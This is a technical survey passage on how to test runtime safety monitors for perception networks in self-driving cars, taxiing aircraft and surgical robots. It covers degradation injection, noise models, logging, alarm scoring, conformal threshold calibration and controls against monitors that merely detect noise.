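The system's operating conditions should determine both the type of degradation and its range of severity. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a place that always has fog, where the lowest severity should be the least fog the system will encounter, not zero. For a network that reads speed-limit signs, Vardal and colleagues chose haze and blur, with five levels of each on a scale from 0 to 1. After inspecting the images, they lowered the maximum to 0.8 for haze and 0.6 for blur to keep the images realistic.

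Lambertenghi and colleagues also set their scale by eye. They strengthened each perturbation until they could no longer understand the scene, took the level just before that as the maximum, and divided the range into five equal steps. This is quick, but level 3 of blur and level 3 of noise need not be equally hard for a network. It helps to log a physical quantity as well, such as the visibility in metres or the standard deviation of the noise.

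A given level of degradation doesn't have a fixed effect on safety either. Lambertenghi and colleagues trained a lane-keeping network separately for each of two simulators. Without perturbations, the car completed every test road in both. When they altered the colour channels, for example by swapping or inverting them, it completed 24% of the runs in one simulator and 82% in the other. They think this is probably because the simulators model the car's movement differently, although the separately trained networks may also have contributed.

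### Using severity as the label

Aher goes a step further than the injection label and turns severity into a continuous health score, which a monitor learns to predict from a single image. The training data are real photographs taken from a car, with twelve synthetic degradations. A fixed share of the images stays clean. The others receive one degradation, or at most two, and each severity comes from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Aher rules out implausible pairs, such as heavy rain with heavy snow. The label is

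H = ∏ (1 − sᵢ)^kᵢ

where sᵢ is the severity of degradation i and kᵢ is an exponent that reflects how dangerous Aher considers it. A clean image scores 1. Scores of 0.9 and above count as healthy, scores from 0.6 up to 0.9 as degraded, and anything lower as critical.

At severity 0.5, lens occlusion scores 0.5^1.84 = 0.28 and JPEG compression scores 0.5^0.76 = 0.59. Both are labelled critical, but compression is only just below the cutoff. With an exponent of 0.73 instead of 0.76, it would score 0.603 and the same image would be labelled degraded. The label therefore depends on Aher's weights as well as the state of the image. The weights have a rationale, since occlusion and blur can hide a pedestrian, while mild compression usually leaves enough detail for perception to work. Aher also says that each vehicle needs its own thresholds.

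Because the scores multiply, two mild degradations can combine into a critical one. Rain at severity 0.2 scores 0.78 and motion blur at 0.2 scores 0.71, but together they score 0.55. Drawing severities uniformly also makes critical labels common. Lens occlusion becomes critical at severity 0.24, so about three-quarters of the images with occlusion alone get that label. Few test sets from real roads would contain so many severe cases.

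The monitor's predicted health differed from the label by 0.064 on average. This shows that the network can recover the formula's result from an image, but not that the formula predicts danger. To test whether it does, Aher ran a separate object detector, YOLOv8, on the same degraded images, raising the severity in steps of 0.1. The monitor warned at the first severity where predicted health fell below 0.8, and the detector counted as failed once its accuracy had dropped by 20%. The lead time is the difference between these two severities, so it isn't measured in seconds.

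| Degradation | Exponent | Label at severity 0.5 | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lens occlusion | 1.84 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Glare | 1.65 | 0.32 | Detector never failed |
| Motion blur | 1.54 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Defocus blur | 1.54 | 0.34 | Detector never failed |
| Fog | 1.30 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Low light | 1.30 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Snow | 1.20 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Rain | 1.10 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Sensor noise | 1.05 | 0.48 | Detector never failed |
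| Exposure shift | 0.95 | 0.52 | Detector never failed |
| Vignetting (dark corners) | 0.77 | 0.59 | Detector never failed |
| JPEG compression | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.90 |

For all seven types of degradation that made the detector fail, the monitor warned before the failure, with a mean lead of 0.47 ± 0.25. A simpler monitor, which measured how far an image's features were from those of clean images, had a lead of 0.19. The detector's own confidence gave no early warning.

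But the monitor also warned about the five degradation types that never made the detector fail at any severity. Those warnings would be false alarms if the error label were based on this detector. All twelve types are critical at severity 0.5, and the exponents do not match the detector's weaknesses. Glare has the second-highest exponent but did not make the detector fail, while compression has the lowest and did. Aher intends the score to describe the camera's input, not the performance of any one detector, so this mismatch is not a fault by the monitor's own standard, but it does show that "critical" does not mean "perception has failed".

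An error in the monitor's estimate lengthened the lead of 0.90 for compression. Since the severities went up to 1 in steps of 0.1, the warning must have come at a severity of 0.1 or below, where the label is at least 0.92. The monitor's estimate was below 0.8, so it was at least 0.12 too low. A monitor that matched the label exactly would have warned at a severity of 0.3.

Vardal and colleagues base the label on measured performance instead. They applied all 25 combinations of haze and blur to 4,110 images of road signs, producing 102,750 images, and measured the network's accuracy on each combination. They labelled a combination "normal operation" if accuracy was at least 70%, "limit speed" if it was between 40% and 70%, and "stop self-driving" if it was below 40%. These labels applied to 15, seven and three combinations, respectively. A monitor trained on them chose the correct label for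 92% of the test images.

The thresholds of 70% and 40% are still a choice, but they apply to the network's accuracy, and a safety analysis of the vehicle can justify them. However, every image takes the label of its group, so in a group where the network is right 70% of the time, three in ten images are labelled "normal" although the network misread them. Recording whether the network misread each image avoids this.

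### Noise that depends on the scene

A tester who injects errors at the perception output needs a distribution to draw them from. The obvious choice is Gaussian noise, independent for each object and each frame. In *Testing the Safety of Self-driving Vehicles by Simulating Perception and Prediction*, Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2020) checked whether such noise resembles the errors of a real system. They ran a real perception system on sensor data from recorded drives with known object positions, then compared its output with five simulated versions. For one of their two motion planners, they measured the distance after three seconds between the path planned from the simulated output and the path planned from the real output.

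| Simulated perception | Difference in planned path |
|---|---|
| No errors | 9.5 cm |
| Gaussian noise, with objects dropped at random | 15.9 cm |
| Mixture of Gaussians fitted to the real errors | 18.0 cm |
| Errors that depend on each object's size and motion | 7.0 cm |
| Errors that depend on the whole scene | 5.6 cm |

Gaussian noise was less realistic than no noise. Fitting the distribution to real errors did not help, so the main problem seems to be that every object had the same distribution. Real errors are more likely in some situations than in others. For example, a perception system often misses a pedestrian who is mostly hidden, and it predicts the movement of a stationary car better than that of one moving irregularly. The best model was a neural network that received the positions and movements of all objects, a map, and the areas hidden from the sensors. Most of the improvement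 came from the object data, and the map and hidden areas added a little more.

Unrealistic noise also makes outcome labels unreliable. With Gaussian noise, the simulation reproduced 92.7% of the scenarios in which the planner would have collided when using real perception. But the overlap that Wong and colleagues report implies that it also added about 169 false collisions for every 100 real ones, so nearly two-thirds of the simulated collisions would not have happened with real perception. The scene-dependent model reproduced fewer of the real collisions (74.3%) but added only about 14 false ones for every 100 real.

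That model gives the same output every time for the same scene, whereas a real detector's errors vary. *EMPERROR* (Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that can draw many different sets of errors for one scene. The model takes the true objects and the map, draws random numbers that represent a pattern of errors, and produces a list of detections. The list can include objects that do not exist, and errors can be related across objects, as when a detector misjudges the headings of a whole row of parked cars in a similar way.

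The EMPERROR paper fitted its model to three camera-based detectors and compared it with fixed Gaussian noise and with models that treat each object separately. For one detector, the gap between simulated and real precision, accumulated over all levels of recall, was 0.082 with fixed Gaussian noise, 0.052 with the best per-object model and 0.038 with EMPERROR. But EMPERROR was no better than the best per-object model for errors in an object's orientation. With that detector, 3.40% of planned paths led to a collision when the planner used its real output, compared with 3.56% when it used EMPERROR's most likely output.

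Hanselmann and colleagues then searched for the most harmful errors that were still plausible under the error model. This raised the collision rate by as much as 85%, from 3.36% to 6.20%. Like the search by Julian and colleagues, this one finds failures but doesn't measure how often they occur. The error model is also specific to one detector, so developers must refit it if they retrain the detector.

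Fremont's team found that the aircraft's shadow confused TaxiNet on clear afternoons, so a similar model for TaxiNet would make errors more likely at those times. A simulator can supply the data to fit this model, but the model would then reproduce the errors that the network makes on simulated images.

### When the degradation starts and how long it lasts

Two disturbances of the same size can have different effects if one persists and the other changes with every frame. Suppose TaxiNet's estimate of cross-track position is always 3 m too high. The controller steers until the estimate is zero, so the aircraft settles 3 m from the centreline. Suppose instead that the error is drawn anew for each image, at one image per second, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3 m. Successive errors push the steering in different directions and largely cancel. For small angles, the TaxiNet equations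 give a standard deviation of 0.9 m for the aircraft's position.

The error label does not capture this difference well. With a 2 m tolerance, it marks every frame of the run with the constant error and about half the frames of the other run, even though the aircraft in that other run stays close to the line.

Many disturbances lie between these extremes. The tester can simulate them by carrying part of each error over to the next frame:

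e ← ρ e + σ √(1 − ρ²) w, with ρ = exp(−Δt / τ)

Here w is a fresh random number from a standard normal distribution, σ is the standard deviation of the error, Δt is the time between frames and τ sets how long an error tends to last. If τ is very short, the error is new in every frame. If τ is 10 seconds and there is one image per second, ρ is 0.90 and the error changes slowly. Zhu and colleagues' model of the aircraft's motion sensors combines a constant offset, a slowly changing offset and fresh noise. In cameras, errors from dirt on the lens and poor calibration persist, while electronic noise is mostly new in each frame.

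Nascimento and colleagues compared two extremes, intermittent and permanent errors. In the intermittent condition, the software randomly selected whether to inject the error in each 14.5 ms control cycle. In the permanent condition, it made this selection once, at the start, and the error then either lasted for the whole run or did not occur. Intermittent errors multiplied the odds of a collision by 2.34, and permanent errors multiplied them by 3.86.

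The noise should start at different times in different runs. If it is present from the first frame, the tester has no earlier clean images on which to check that the monitor raises no alarm. If it always starts after ten seconds, a monitor that uses past frames could learn the timing. Some runs should also return to clean images before the end, to test whether the alarm stops.

### Seeds and clean twins

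A clean twin, the same run without the degradation, shows whether the aircraft would have left the runway anyway. The two runs must differ only in the degradation, so the scenario and the noise need separate random seeds. If the scenario and the noise draw from the same sequence of random numbers, turning off the noise can also change the clouds or the starting position.

The injection software should keep running in the twin, with the severity at zero, because results from Nascimento and colleagues suggest that the software may affect a run even when it injects no error. With the module off, the smallest distance between the car and the crossing traffic averaged 8.62 m. In the permanent condition, it averaged 1.73 m less. But the probability of an error in those runs was 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% or 50%, in roughly equal numbers, so only about 18% of them should have contained one. If the other 82%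 had matched the baseline, the affected runs would have had to be 9.5 m closer on average, which is more than the entire baseline distance.

So runs without an active error must also have differed from the baseline. Switching on the module may have changed something else, such as the timing of the control loop. The distance fell by nearly as much at a probability of 1% (1.62 m) as at 50% (1.77 m), which also suggests this. The collision results look less affected, since the odds of a collision did not differ significantly from the baseline at 1% and were 8.53 times as high at 50%.

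Nascimento and colleagues recommend that future studies report how many errors were active, particularly for rare permanent errors. The tester should likewise base the injection label on the active errors rather than the settings.

In a closed loop, a run with injected noise and its noise-free twin soon record different views, so comparing frame 200 of one with frame 200 of the other does not isolate the effect of the noise. The tester can measure that effect by saving each image before degrading it and running the network on both versions, using only the output from the degraded version to control the aircraft.

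### What to log

Nascimento and colleagues logged the time, the position and speed of every vehicle, and the steering, throttle and brake commands. For each run they also stored the injection settings, the smallest distance and whether there was a collision. Zhu and colleagues label each sequence with its conditions, so that users can group errors by airport, weather, distance to the runway or how much of the runway is hidden. They also store the runway's exact geometry, so that users can project its corners into the image from the true camera position and measure how far a detector's corners are from the projected ones.

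If the tester makes several versions of one image, such as the 25 versions of each road sign in the work of Vardal and colleagues, the log should identify the original. All versions of an image should go into the same set, either training or test, because otherwise the monitor is tested on scenes it was trained on.

An invented record for the taxiing aircraft, eight seconds into a run, might look like this:

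| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Run and clean twin | 412 and 412-C |
| Scenario seed and noise seed | 77 and 9031 |
| Injection point and type | Finished image, Gaussian noise |
| Severity | Standard deviation of 0.05, for pixel values from 0 to 1 |
| Active period | 6 s to 14 s |
| True state | p = 2.1 m, θ = 1.4° |
| Estimate from the degraded image | p̂ = −0.9 m, θ̂ = 0.8° |
| Estimate from the clean copy | p̂ = 2.0 m, θ̂ = 1.5° |
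| Steering angle | 0.3° |
| End of run | Left the runway at 17 s |
| End of clean twin | Stayed on the runway |

The injection label for this step is 1 because the noise was active. The error label is also 1 with a tolerance of 2 m, because the position estimate was off by 3 m, and the clean copy shows that the noise caused nearly all of that error. The outcome label is 1 with a horizon of 10 seconds. If the twin had also left the runway, all three labels would still be 1, but the tester could no longer attribute the failure to the noise.

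## Scoring the monitor and setting its alarm threshold

A 20-second taxiing run at 25 images per second contains 500 images, but they aren't 500 separate tests, because neighbouring images look almost alike and share the same runway, weather and injected noise. As with versions of one image, all images from a run therefore belong in the same set, either training or test, along with the run's clean twin and any other run with the same scenario seed.

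The tester needs three sets of runs: one to train the monitor, one to set its alarm threshold and one for the final score. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) kept these sets separate in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, which tests a monitor for surgical robots on four tasks, such as picking up a needle. Their final score came from 320 failed runs and 80 successful ones.

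### The first alarm and the first fault

Huang and colleagues count a failed run as detected if the risk score exceeds the threshold at or after the labelled onset of the failure. A successful run counts as a false alarm if the score exceeds the threshold at any point. They report alarms before the onset separately. The delay averaged 0.98 seconds, but ranged from 0.07 seconds when artificial blood covered the image to 3.44 seconds when the needle started in an unusual position.

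An aircraft that has to brake needs the alarm sooner. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) therefore counts a detection only if the alarm comes at or before the first perception fault. Suppose the noise starts at 6 seconds and the first fault, which also marks the onset of the failure, comes at 12. A single alarm at 12.5 seconds is a detection for Huang and colleagues but a miss for Sinha and colleagues. If the only alarm comes at 4 seconds, Sinha and colleagues count a detection and Huang and colleagues a miss. That alarm can't be a response to the noise, which hadn't started, so the tester should also report how many first alarms came before the injection.

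False alarms also need to be counted per run. If a monitor flagged 1% of safe images and its errors were independent, it would raise at least one false alarm in 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99% of safe runs with 500 images. Real errors cluster in time, so the share would be lower, but the rate per image isn't enough to calculate how much lower.

### Scores at each noise strength

A single score for all degraded runs doesn't show how the monitor's performance changes with severity. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested Alpamayo R1, a driving model that plans a path and explains the plan in words. They used 1,996 recorded driving scenes, each clean and with eight degradations. Their alarm went off if the explanation for the degraded images differed by even a word from the explanation for the clean images. They counted a case as unsafe if the planned path deviated from the clean one by more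 than 5 m.

The table gives their results for Gaussian noise. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct.

| Standard deviation of noise | Unsafe cases | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18.8% | 78.7% | 4.1% | 81.8% | 0.873 |
| 30 | 48.5% | 60.1% | 11.3% | 83.4% | 0.744 |
| 50 | 61.0% | 62.4% | 18.9% | 83.8% | 0.717 |
| 70 | 70.6% | 63.3% | 27.1% | 84.9% | 0.681 |

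The alarm became less reliable as the noise grew. It also did worse in thicker fog, with the AUROC falling from 0.864 in light fog to 0.749 in heavy fog. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suspect that under heavy noise the model defaults to common phrases in its explanation, while the planned path still depends on the degraded images. The AUROC over all eight degradations was 0.773, but this figure depends on how many cases of each severity the test contains.

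Precision rose slightly even as the alarm got worse, because a larger share of cases were unsafe and an alarm was more likely to be right by chance. If only 18.8% of cases had been unsafe at the strongest noise, the same recall and false-alarm rate would have given a precision of 35%.

The "unsafe" label in this test is also questionable. The paper's formula combines the deviation at all 64 points of the planned path, so a path that is 0.63 m off at every point already counts as unsafe. At the weakest noise, nearly a fifth of cases got this label, but the changed plans were, on average, about as accurate as the originals. Their average distance from the path the car really took rose by only 0.01 m, which was not statistically significant.

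The alarm also requires a clean copy of each degraded image, which a vehicle on the road doesn't have. Priyadershi and Frtunikj say they are not proposing it as a usable monitor in this form. Their test is also open-loop.

### Correcting for the failure rate

Testers include many failures so that they can measure recall, but this makes precision look much better than it would be in operation. Let r be the recall, f the false-alarm rate and π the share of runs that fail. Then

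precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

Suppose a monitor has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, both counted by run. In 10,000 runs, the results would be:

| | 50% of runs fail | 1% of runs fail |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 5,000 | 100 |
| Correct alarms | 4,500 | 90 |
| Safe runs | 5,000 | 9,900 |
| False alarms | 250 | 495 |
| Precision | 94.7% | 15.4% |

At the lower failure rate, more than five in six alarms are false. To make half the alarms correct, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.9% without losing recall.

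In the test by Huang and colleagues, 80% of the runs failed. Their best monitor, which used a camera on the robot's wrist, caught 306 of the 320 failures and raised a false alarm in two of the 80 successful runs, so its precision (the share of alarms that were correct) was 99%. If only 1% of runs failed, the same recall and false-alarm rate would give a precision of 28%. With two false alarms in 80 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate is about 0.7% to 8.7%, which puts that precision anywhere from 10% to 58%. Narrowing the range would mainly require more successful runs.

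The formula also assumes that recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same in operation, which requires a mix of cases similar to the test's. In Priyadershi and Frtunikj's results, a test with equal numbers of cases at the weakest and strongest noise gives a recall of 67% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. If nine in ten cases had the weakest noise, the figures would be 74% and 5%. A tester who has reported each severity separately can recalculate the overall scores for any expected mix.

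Recall also depends on the type of failure. Huang and colleagues' wrist-camera monitor caught all 40 failures in which they had added blood and blur to the image, but only 13 of 20 in which the robot failed to line up a ring with a post. It caught 98.7% of the 230 failures they provoked and 87.8% of the 90 the robot produced on its own. The overall recall of 95.6% therefore depends on the mix of the two in the test.

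### Which data should set the threshold

A high AUROC means that a good threshold exists, but the developer still has to find it. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, studied how the choice of tuning data affects the result. They tested 24 monitors of image classifiers against nine threats, which included unfamiliar objects, blur, changed brightness and deliberate attacks. For each threat they tuned the threshold on four sets of images:

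- ordinary images only
- ordinary images and the threat in question
- ordinary images and the other eight threats
- ordinary images and all nine threats

Thresholds worked best when they were tuned on ordinary images and the one threat the monitor would later face. Adding the eight other threats to the tuning set cancelled this advantage. When the developer did not know the threat, tuning on ordinary images alone worked better than tuning on a collection of unrelated threats, provided the tuning used a suitable measure. A threshold tuned on a broad mixture of injected degradations can therefore be worse than one tuned without any.

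Some measures give a high score to a monitor that flags everything. A common choice is F1, which combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If 80% of the tuning cases are errors, a monitor that flags every case has a precision of 80%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.89. In 116 of 864 experiments, tuning for F1 produced a threshold that flagged every input. Dang and colleagues obtained more balanced results with the geometric mean of recall and the share of correct answers that the monitor accepts. This mean is zero for a monitor that flags everything, because such a monitor accepts no correct answers.

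### Limiting false alarms with successful runs

A developer can choose an acceptable error rate and derive the threshold from it instead of searching for the best score. Conformal prediction methods do this using the ranks of scores in a calibration set. They require no assumption about the shape of the score distribution, but new cases must come from the same conditions as the calibration cases.

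Huang and colleagues set the alarm threshold to limit false alarms. For each task, they recorded the highest risk score in each of 19 successful runs and used the highest of these as the threshold. The peak score of a new successful run is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 1/20, or 5%, chance of ranking first and causing a false alarm. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes this use of each run's peak score as simple but conservative. An alternative is to vary the threshold during the run. With a varying threshold, Huang and colleagues' wrist-camera monitor raised no false alarms in the test, but its recall fell to 87.5%.

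The 5% limit is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have collected. A particular set of 19 runs may happen to have low scores, which makes the threshold too low. If all 19 peaks lie below the level that 10% of successful runs exceed, the true false-alarm rate is above 10%. The probability of this is 0.9¹⁹, or about 14%.

This method puts no limit on misses, because no failed run enters the calculation.

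### Limiting misses with first faults

Sinha and colleagues calibrated their monitor on faults to limit misses. Their simulated aircraft taxied at about 5 m/s on a runway whose edges were 6 m from the centreline. They trained the perception network on 40,000 images from clear mornings. The monitor's anomaly score measured how poorly a second network reproduced each camera image, as in SelfOracle. An alarm made the aircraft brake to a stop. The controller planned every move so that braking would keep the aircraft on the runway. A timely alarm was therefore enough to prevent an excursion.

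The calibration works as follows:

1. Define a fault. Here it is an estimate that is wrong by more than 1.3 m in cross-track position or 7° in heading.
2. Run the system with a supervisor, a program that reads the true error from the simulator and brakes the aircraft at the first fault. Sinha and colleagues collected 100 such runs. Each had a one-in-three chance of a degradation, such as darkness, motion blur, Gaussian noise, rain or snow. It began after 13 to 19 seconds and grew to its full severity over five seconds.
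3. Store the anomaly score at the first fault of each run. Runs without a fault add nothing. Call the number of stored scores n.
4. In operation, compare the current anomaly score with the stored ones at every time step. If k of them are higher, calculate q = (k + 1)/(n + 1). A random draw settles ties.
5. Raise the alarm if q ≤ 1 − δ, where δ is the chosen risk level.

Storing one score per run avoids the problem of similar neighbouring images, because runs are independent of each other, unlike the images within a run. Also, only the first fault matters here, because the aircraft brakes as soon as the alarm goes off.

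The probability of a miss, given that a fault occurs, has the following bound:

P(miss) ≤ δ + 1/(n + 1) + TV(P, P′)

P is the distribution of the true state, the network's estimate and the anomaly score for first faults in calibration, and P′ is the corresponding distribution in deployment. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

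With 49 stored faults, 1/(n + 1) is 2%. If deployment matches calibration, the third term is zero, so the developer sets δ to 8% to meet a target of 10%. The monitor then raises the alarm when q ≤ 0.92, or when at most 45 of the 49 stored scores are higher than the current one, so the threshold is the fourth-lowest stored score. A new fault is equally likely to take any of 50 ranks, and the monitor misses it only in the lowest four, so the probability of a miss is 8%. The extra 2% in the bound allows for rounding when δ doesn't correspond to a whole number of ranks.

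A stricter target requires more faults. With nine or fewer faults, the monitor can meet a 10% target only by flagging everything. For a 1% target, a useful monitor needs at least 100 faults. If every degraded run had a fault and no other runs did, collecting 49 faults would take about 150 runs.

Sinha and colleagues then tested the monitor on 900 new runs. The miss rate stayed within the bound at every risk level they tried, and false alarms were close to zero for targets as low as 5%. With a target of 10%, no aircraft left the runway. The low false-alarm rate comes from the anomaly score rather than the calibration. If the score had no relation to faults, the same procedure would still limit misses, but only by flagging nearly everything.

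More than 80% of the aircraft that the monitor stopped would otherwise have left the runway, and the rest stopped unnecessarily. These unnecessary stops hardly appear in the false-alarm rate, because Sinha and colleagues counted a false alarm only when no perception fault occurred in the run. The monitor therefore had almost no false alarms when runs were labeled by perception error, but more when they were labeled by outcome. Sinha and colleagues suggest tuning future monitors to detect only faults that would lead to a failure.

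### Faults that the calibration runs did not contain

The 900 test runs had the same mix of weather as the 100 calibration runs. Sinha and colleagues also used the same controller in both, with the supervisor in place of the monitor during calibration. This makes the third term of the bound zero, so the experiment supports the first two terms but does not test the effect of new conditions.

If the distance between calibration faults and deployment faults is 0.3, the bound in the example becomes 8% + 2% + 30% = 40%. No choice of δ can bring it back to 10%, because the third term alone is 30%.

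A distance of 0.3 could arise if 30% of the first faults in deployment had a cause that never occurred in calibration. Suppose these faults leave the image sharp and familiar, and the monitor misses all of them. It still misses 8% of the other faults, so the overall miss rate is 0.7 × 8% + 30% = 35.6%. If the new faults produced high anomaly scores, the monitor would catch them and the miss rate would fall to 5.6%. The bound is 40% in both cases because it has to cover the worst case. The developer can't calculate the distance from the calibration runs alone, and Sinha and colleagues note that it has no tight bound without further assumptions.

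Chakraborty and colleagues tested a calibrated threshold under new conditions. Their failure detector gives each image a score from 0 to 1. They trained it on images of three runways in the morning and at night, with labels from the reachable tube. To set the threshold, they used only the unsafe images in a calibration set of 40,000 taken under the same conditions. For a target recall of 99.5%, this lowered the threshold from the usual 0.5 to 0.019. They then tested the detector in the evening, on the same three runways and two new ones.

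| Threshold | Mean recall | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.0% | 94.3% |
| Calibrated under training conditions | 99.2% | 89.8% |
| Recalibrated with images from the test conditions | 99.5% | 87.3% |

Calibration reduced the average miss rate from 2.0% to 0.8%, but total errors rose from 5.7% to 10.2% of images. The increase was largest on a new runway at San Francisco, where accuracy under a clear sky fell from 84.8% to 72.3%, and then to 67.0% after recalibration. Recall fell short of the target until the calibration set included images from the test conditions. Chakraborty and colleagues had expected this, because the guarantee does not carry over to new runways or times of day.

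Their guarantee also applies to single images from randomly sampled states, whereas Sinha and colleagues' guarantee applies to whole runs. With a recall of 99.5% per image, the detector would be very unlikely to miss every unsafe image in a run if its misses were independent, but it may do so if they share a cause.

One test runway had yellow lines that confused TaxiNet, and the detector often missed the resulting failures because none of the training runways had yellow lines. A mean recall of 99% can hide a gap like this if the affected images are a small part of the test set. Many of the detector's other errors were near the boundary of the reachable tube, where nearly identical images can have different labels.

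### Calibrating the perception system

Calibration can also apply to the position estimate itself. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025), the perception network returns a set of possible states instead of a single estimate. Calibration makes the set large enough to contain the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95%. A safety filter, called a shield, then allows an action only if it is safe in every state in the set.

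For example, suppose the set contains the states "far left" and "centre". Steering right may be safe in both, in which case the shield allows it. If the set contains "far left" and "far right", there may be no action safe in both. The system then needs a fallback, much as it would after an alarm.

Scarbro and colleagues tested the method on a simulated wheeled robot that stood in for the taxiing aircraft. They collected 5,500 images, used 15% of them for calibration and divided the robot's position and heading into 15 states. Raising the required probability from 95% to 99% or 99.5% produced larger sets, which led to fewer failures but left the robot stuck more often. Compared with a shield that treated each estimate as correct, the robot completed more runs at 95% but fewer at the higher levels, because it got stuck so often.

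These results come from a mathematical model of up to 30 steps, not from roll-outs with a camera. The model replaces the camera and network with a table of how often each true state produced each set of estimates. It draws new estimates at every step using only the current true state, so it leaves out errors that persist from one image to the next.

The calibration images also came from random positions on the taxiway, whereas a robot under the shield's control visits some positions more than others. Scarbro and colleagues therefore don't claim a guarantee for the complete system. They propose collecting new images with the shield running, recalibrating on them and repeating the process, but leave testing whether this would secure the guarantee to future work.

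## Checking whether the monitor detects failure or only noise

A monitor can have a high AUROC and a calibrated threshold and still respond only to noise. If most failures in the test are noisy and most successes are clean, the monitor can score well just by recognising noise. It may even respond to traces left by the software that added the noise, and so might not react to noise from a real camera.

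### How recognising noise earns a high score

Suppose a tester runs 500 noisy roll-outs, of which 400 fail, and 500 clean ones, of which 20 fail. This is a more extreme mix than in the earlier example of 1,000 roll-outs. A monitor that gives every noisy run a risk score of 1 and every clean run a score of 0 has an AUROC of 0.89. But within each group its AUROC is 0.5, because every run in the group has the same score.

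*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026), which examines how well scores predict whether a language model will solve a problem, gives a formula that explains the gap:

AUROC = λ × AUROC_within + (1 − λ) × AUROC_between

AUROC compares pairs of one failure and one success, and λ is the share of pairs in which both runs are noisy or both are clean. Of the 420 × 580 = 243,600 pairs, 49,600 are of this kind, so λ is 0.204. These pairs are all ties, and each tie counts as half. In the remaining pairs, the failure is nearly always the noisy run, and the monitor ranks 99.0% of them correctly. The AUROC is therefore 0.204 × 0.5 + 0.796 × 0.990 = 0.89.

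The result depends on which groups the tester chooses and how large they are. Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, measured this with an image classifier on photographs with 15 types of corruption. The classifier's error rate ranged from 24.7% under slight brightening to 93.0% under heavy impulse noise. They compared confidence scores in pairs as failure detectors, and in 14 of 18 comparisons the same score won on every corruption type. For one of those 14, some mix of types still reversed the order on new images by at least 0.05.

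Pooling can also make a good monitor look bad. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) warns that inconsistent rankings between groups can lower the overall AUC even when the ranking within each group is good. For example, suppose a test has five severities with equal numbers of cases, and half the cases at each severity fail. A monitor might rank every failure above every success of the same severity, but score all cases at one severity above all cases at the next. Its pooled AUROC would be 0.6.

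In roll-outs, a monitor can also use elapsed time as a shortcut. If a robot stops as soon as it succeeds but a failed attempt continues to the time limit, the length of the run reveals the outcome. *EgoOddball* (2026), an audit of failure detectors for robots, deals with this by comparing alarms over a common observation window. A monitor may legitimately use elapsed time, but the tester needs to know how much of its score comes from that alone.

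### Testing on degraded inputs only

The circularity control removes the clean cases from the test. The remaining inputs are all degraded, so the monitor can't separate failures from successes just by detecting that noise is present.

Pham, Cao and Huynh (2026), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, ran this control on video from robotic surgery. A neural network marks the pixels that belong to surgical instruments, and the monitor judges whether the resulting mask is wrong. They scored each mask by intersection over union, the area shared by the predicted and true masks divided by the area that either covers. If an instrument covers 100 pixels and the network marks 90, with 80 in common, the score is 80/110 = 0.73. They counted a frame as a failure if its score was below 0.75 or, in a more lenient version, below 0.5.

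Their monitor combines 22 measurements of the network's confidence, the shape of the mask, how the mask changes from frame to frame, and the image quality. They tested it on 825 frames from three operations. They then applied six corruptions to every frame at five severities, which gave 24,750 corrupted frames. The corruptions were Gaussian blur, Gaussian noise, motion blur, changed brightness, changed contrast and JPEG compression.

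The table gives the results for corrupted frames only, with 0.75 as the cutoff for failure. Entropy is a simple measure of how uncertain the network's output is.

| Severity | AUROC of monitor | AUROC of entropy | Correct frames flagged by monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.807 | 0.484 | 8.0% |
| 2 | 0.822 | 0.505 | 22.3% |
| 3 | 0.827 | 0.483 | 40.4% |
| 4 | 0.861 | 0.366 | 35.8% |
| 5 | 0.825 | 0.478 | 8.9% |
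| All | 0.946 | 0.594 | 12.6% |

Pham and colleagues present the pooled AUROC of 0.946 as evidence that the monitor predicts failure and does not merely detect corruption. Within each severity level, however, the AUROC is only 0.81 to 0.86. Part of the pooled figure must come from recognising severity, because that figure also compares failures under heavy corruption with successes under light corruption. The within-severity figures are still well above chance, so the monitor does more than measure severity.

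Even within a single severity, the monitor may score well partly by recognising the corruption type. Each severity includes six types, and some may cause more failures than others. A stricter control would compare only frames with the same type and severity.

The false alarms suggest that the monitor responds to the degradation itself. At severity 3 it flagged two in five frames that the network had segmented correctly, five times the rate at severity 1. But at severity 5 the rate fell to 8.9%, whereas a monitor that responded only to severity would have flagged even more of these frames than at severity 3. The frames still segmented correctly at severity 5 may mostly have had less harmful types of corruption, which the monitor distinguished from the others.

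### Leaving one type of degradation out of training

A held-out degradation test checks whether the monitor has learned to recognize only the degradations in its training data. The tester trains the monitor on all degradation types except one, tests it on the missing type, and repeats this for each type.

Pham and colleagues' monitor averaged an AUROC of 0.814 on held-out corruptions, compared with 0.827 when it had trained on all six. Among the held-out types, AUROC was highest for contrast (0.912) and lowest for JPEG compression (0.773). Entropy had an average AUROC of 0.481. The small drop on held-out corruptions is good evidence that the monitor did not depend on traces of one corruption program.

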